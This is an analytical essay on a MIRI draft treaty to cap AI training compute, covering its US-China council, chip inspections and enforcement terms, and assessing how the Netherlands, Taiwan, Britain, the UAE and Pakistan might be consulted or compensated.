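In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed text for a cap. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research into better algorithms, since otherwise models would keep improving below the limit. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk, and slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Japan's planned Noetra cluster would reach it in about two hours, so the draft would leave no room for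 the small national programmes that the nuclear treaties tolerated.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and it would fund the technical body that ran the inspections and appoint its head. Either member could veto the technical body's proposals. The council could add members and invite selected countries to join its debates, a form of consultation at its discretion. Every country that joined the agreement could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect once the United States and China agreed on it.

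A country would join by accepting the same limits and inspections as the other members. In return, it could keep its AI chips, buy more with a presumption of approval, and keep running existing models. Non-members could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would need authorisation even for other advanced chips, such as those in phones. They might still be able to rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could monitor it, although Scher and colleagues mention banning that too.

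Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the banned level. Members would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, then use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a banned model. Chips they could not check would have to stay off.

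Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but that the vast majority of verification methods still needed years of research. They also worry that distributed training, in which many small sites work on one model, would force inspectors to watch quite modest data centres.

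A state that refused to join would first lose its supply of chips. If it then pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, appeal to the Security Council and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and would remain a possible target afterwards.

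### A council of two

Scher and colleagues want a small council because the agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to approve changes. They also think the council should reflect where power lies, and they leave open which states might bargain their way onto it. Speed matters because, by their estimate, the next country would catch up with the United States and China in a couple of years if only those two stopped.

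Speed is a weaker argument for a small council than it looks. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately in an emergency, and the change stands for 30 days. Ten governments could surely meet in that time. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members.

Having only two members on the council also creates a problem for enforcement, because a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site) needs the council's consensus. The United States could block an inspection of an American site and China could block one of a Chinese site, but no other country in the deal could do the same for its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely heavily on their own spies as well, which would partly make up for blocked inspections.

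The terms on leaving are harder to defend. Two governments could change the rules after Japan had joined, and Japan could leave only by surrendering its computing power. These terms would not meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of ongoing consent, even if every parliament had ratified the original text. The self-defence claim used to justify armed enforcement is as weak here as in the campaigners' plan for a middle-power coalition.

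Critics also ask why either superpower would give up its freedom to build. The drafters answer that world leaders would sign only once they were frightened of superintelligence, and that refusing would then look unattractive. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, though it concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and less external than an invading army. The comparison should worry smaller countries. Poland fought Germany from the first day of the war, yet at Tehran and Yalta the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to move its eastern border without including the Polish government in London.

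### Four countries under a cap

If the United States and China adopted a cap on roughly MIRI's terms, the Netherlands would have to stop selling chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, and each sale to a member would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. The Chinese government could then block the sale of a Dutch machine to Japan. An annual limit on chip production, which the draft allows, would also shrink ASML's market.

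The Dutch government could refuse to license new machines, which would take years to have an effect, or stop ASML from maintaining existing ones, which would have an effect sooner. ASML's dependence on light sources made in California limits this leverage. Compensation would help with lost sales but would not give the government back control over its most important company, and a national AI programme would not help at all. Consultation fits best, provided the Dutch also get a consent clause like the one that missile-hosting countries obtained in 1987, so that nobody could change the rules on equipment without their agreement.

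Taiwan would have to let inspectors into the factories that make most of the world's leading chips, accept limits on output, and close any plant that inspectors could not monitor. It could hardly sign, because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors visit Taiwan under an arrangement with the United States. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both council members. That could give China, which claims the island, details of Taiwan's factories.

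Taiwan could stop shipping chips, which would hurt American developers within months, but the United States supplies its weapons. Limits on chip output would also weaken Taiwan's position over time. Consulting Taiwan would not be enough, because its main fear is that American negotiators will trade away its security to get China to sign. It needs a guarantee in American law that chip terms will stay separate from arms sales and that Chinese officials will get no information from inside its chip plants. Beijing would object to both promises, so Taiwan may be the hardest country to fit into any cap.

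Britain would be asked to put its AI firms under foreign supervision. Any training run there above 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The research ban would also affect Google DeepMind's laboratories in London. Britain has little hardware to withhold, but it could refuse entry to inspectors, keep its testers at home, and veto a Security Council resolution imposing the cap on all countries.

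Britain has the most to gain from consultation, since it has benefited from early, discreet consultation before and its AI Security Institute has expertise that both powers could use. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's testers. Both might accept testers from a third country, although Chinese officials could regard British testers as allies of the United States. The institute is already the kind of national programme that Britain needs, and guaranteed access to unreleased models would keep it useful.

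The United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres and American forces but has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. It would have to declare its clusters, open them to inspectors, and probably turn away some Chinese customers. It could withhold sites, electricity and investment, or buy Chinese chips instead. Its main worry is that the United States will cut off its chips after it has paid for the buildings. Guaranteeing access in yearly instalments, each released after a year of successful inspections, would address this. Consultation would matter for the inspection rules, which would need the Emirates' consent anyway. Its own AI models would not protect it, because it would need imported chips to train and run them. As a small state without nuclear weapons, it would also have more reason than most to fear the draft's provision for air strikes.

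### A partner of China

Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, could buy chips only through monitored trade and would have to accept that Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models. It could refuse to sign, or it could host undeclared data centres, but Beijing needs almost nothing from it to make a deal. China has no known procedure for consulting the organisation's members about its talks with Washington. A promise of continued access to Chinese models would answer most of Pakistan's fear that safety rules will deny it technology. The models it has already downloaded are an inexpensive substitute for a national programme, although the draft would limit further training of them to 10²³ operations. Russia can veto a Security Council resolution, so it could ask for more, and China would probably have to consult it.

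### Scoring the arrangements

Each score below compares a deal that includes the arrangement with the same deal without it. An asterisk marks a score inferred without a direct precedent. The other scores rest on the historical case given as the reason, but applying a nuclear case to AI is still a judgement.

| Deal | Arrangement | Stability | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert channel | Consultation | Little change.* No ally gains by upsetting a warning system. | Slightly higher.* Allies help to decide which incidents count. |
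| Alert channel | Side guarantee | Mixed.* Allies support the channel, but China may report less if others read its alerts. | Higher.* The countries at risk get the warning. |
| Alert channel | National programme | Little change.* An ally's cyber agency does not affect what the two powers report. | Little change.* The channel puts duties only on the two powers anyway. |
| Testing standards | Consultation | Higher.* Allied testers can find weak tests, and allied companies will use the same ones. | Higher. Outsiders amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they signed it. |
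| Testing standards | Side guarantee | Slightly higher.* Allies with access to models have less reason to write rival standards. | Slightly higher.* It helps allies but nobody else. |
| Testing standards | National programme | Higher.* A second laboratory makes a bad test easier to spot. | Higher.* Outsiders get independent information about the models. |
| Verified cap | Consultation | Higher. In 1987 the host countries' consent made inspections possible. | Higher among allies only.* Kenya and Indonesia still have no say. |
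| Verified cap | Side guarantee | Higher if it comes in instalments. Ukraine gave up warheads as reactor fuel arrived. | Mixed.* Allies are better off, but others may think their consent was for sale. |
| Verified cap | National programme | Higher under a loose cap, lower under a tight one. British and French missiles mattered more as the superpowers' arsenals shrank. | Slightly higher.* An ally that could afford to refuse gives more meaningful consent. |

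An ally's chances also depend on when it asks to be consulted. Scher and colleagues describe a path in which the two powers first share information about AI, then warn each other before large training runs, and only later negotiate a cap. Other countries' reports would follow the format the two had already worked out. If an ally waited for the cap, Washington and Beijing would already have defined what counts as a chip, a training run and an adequate test. Those definitions are likely to begin in the talks on testing models before release, so allies should press for consultation there first.
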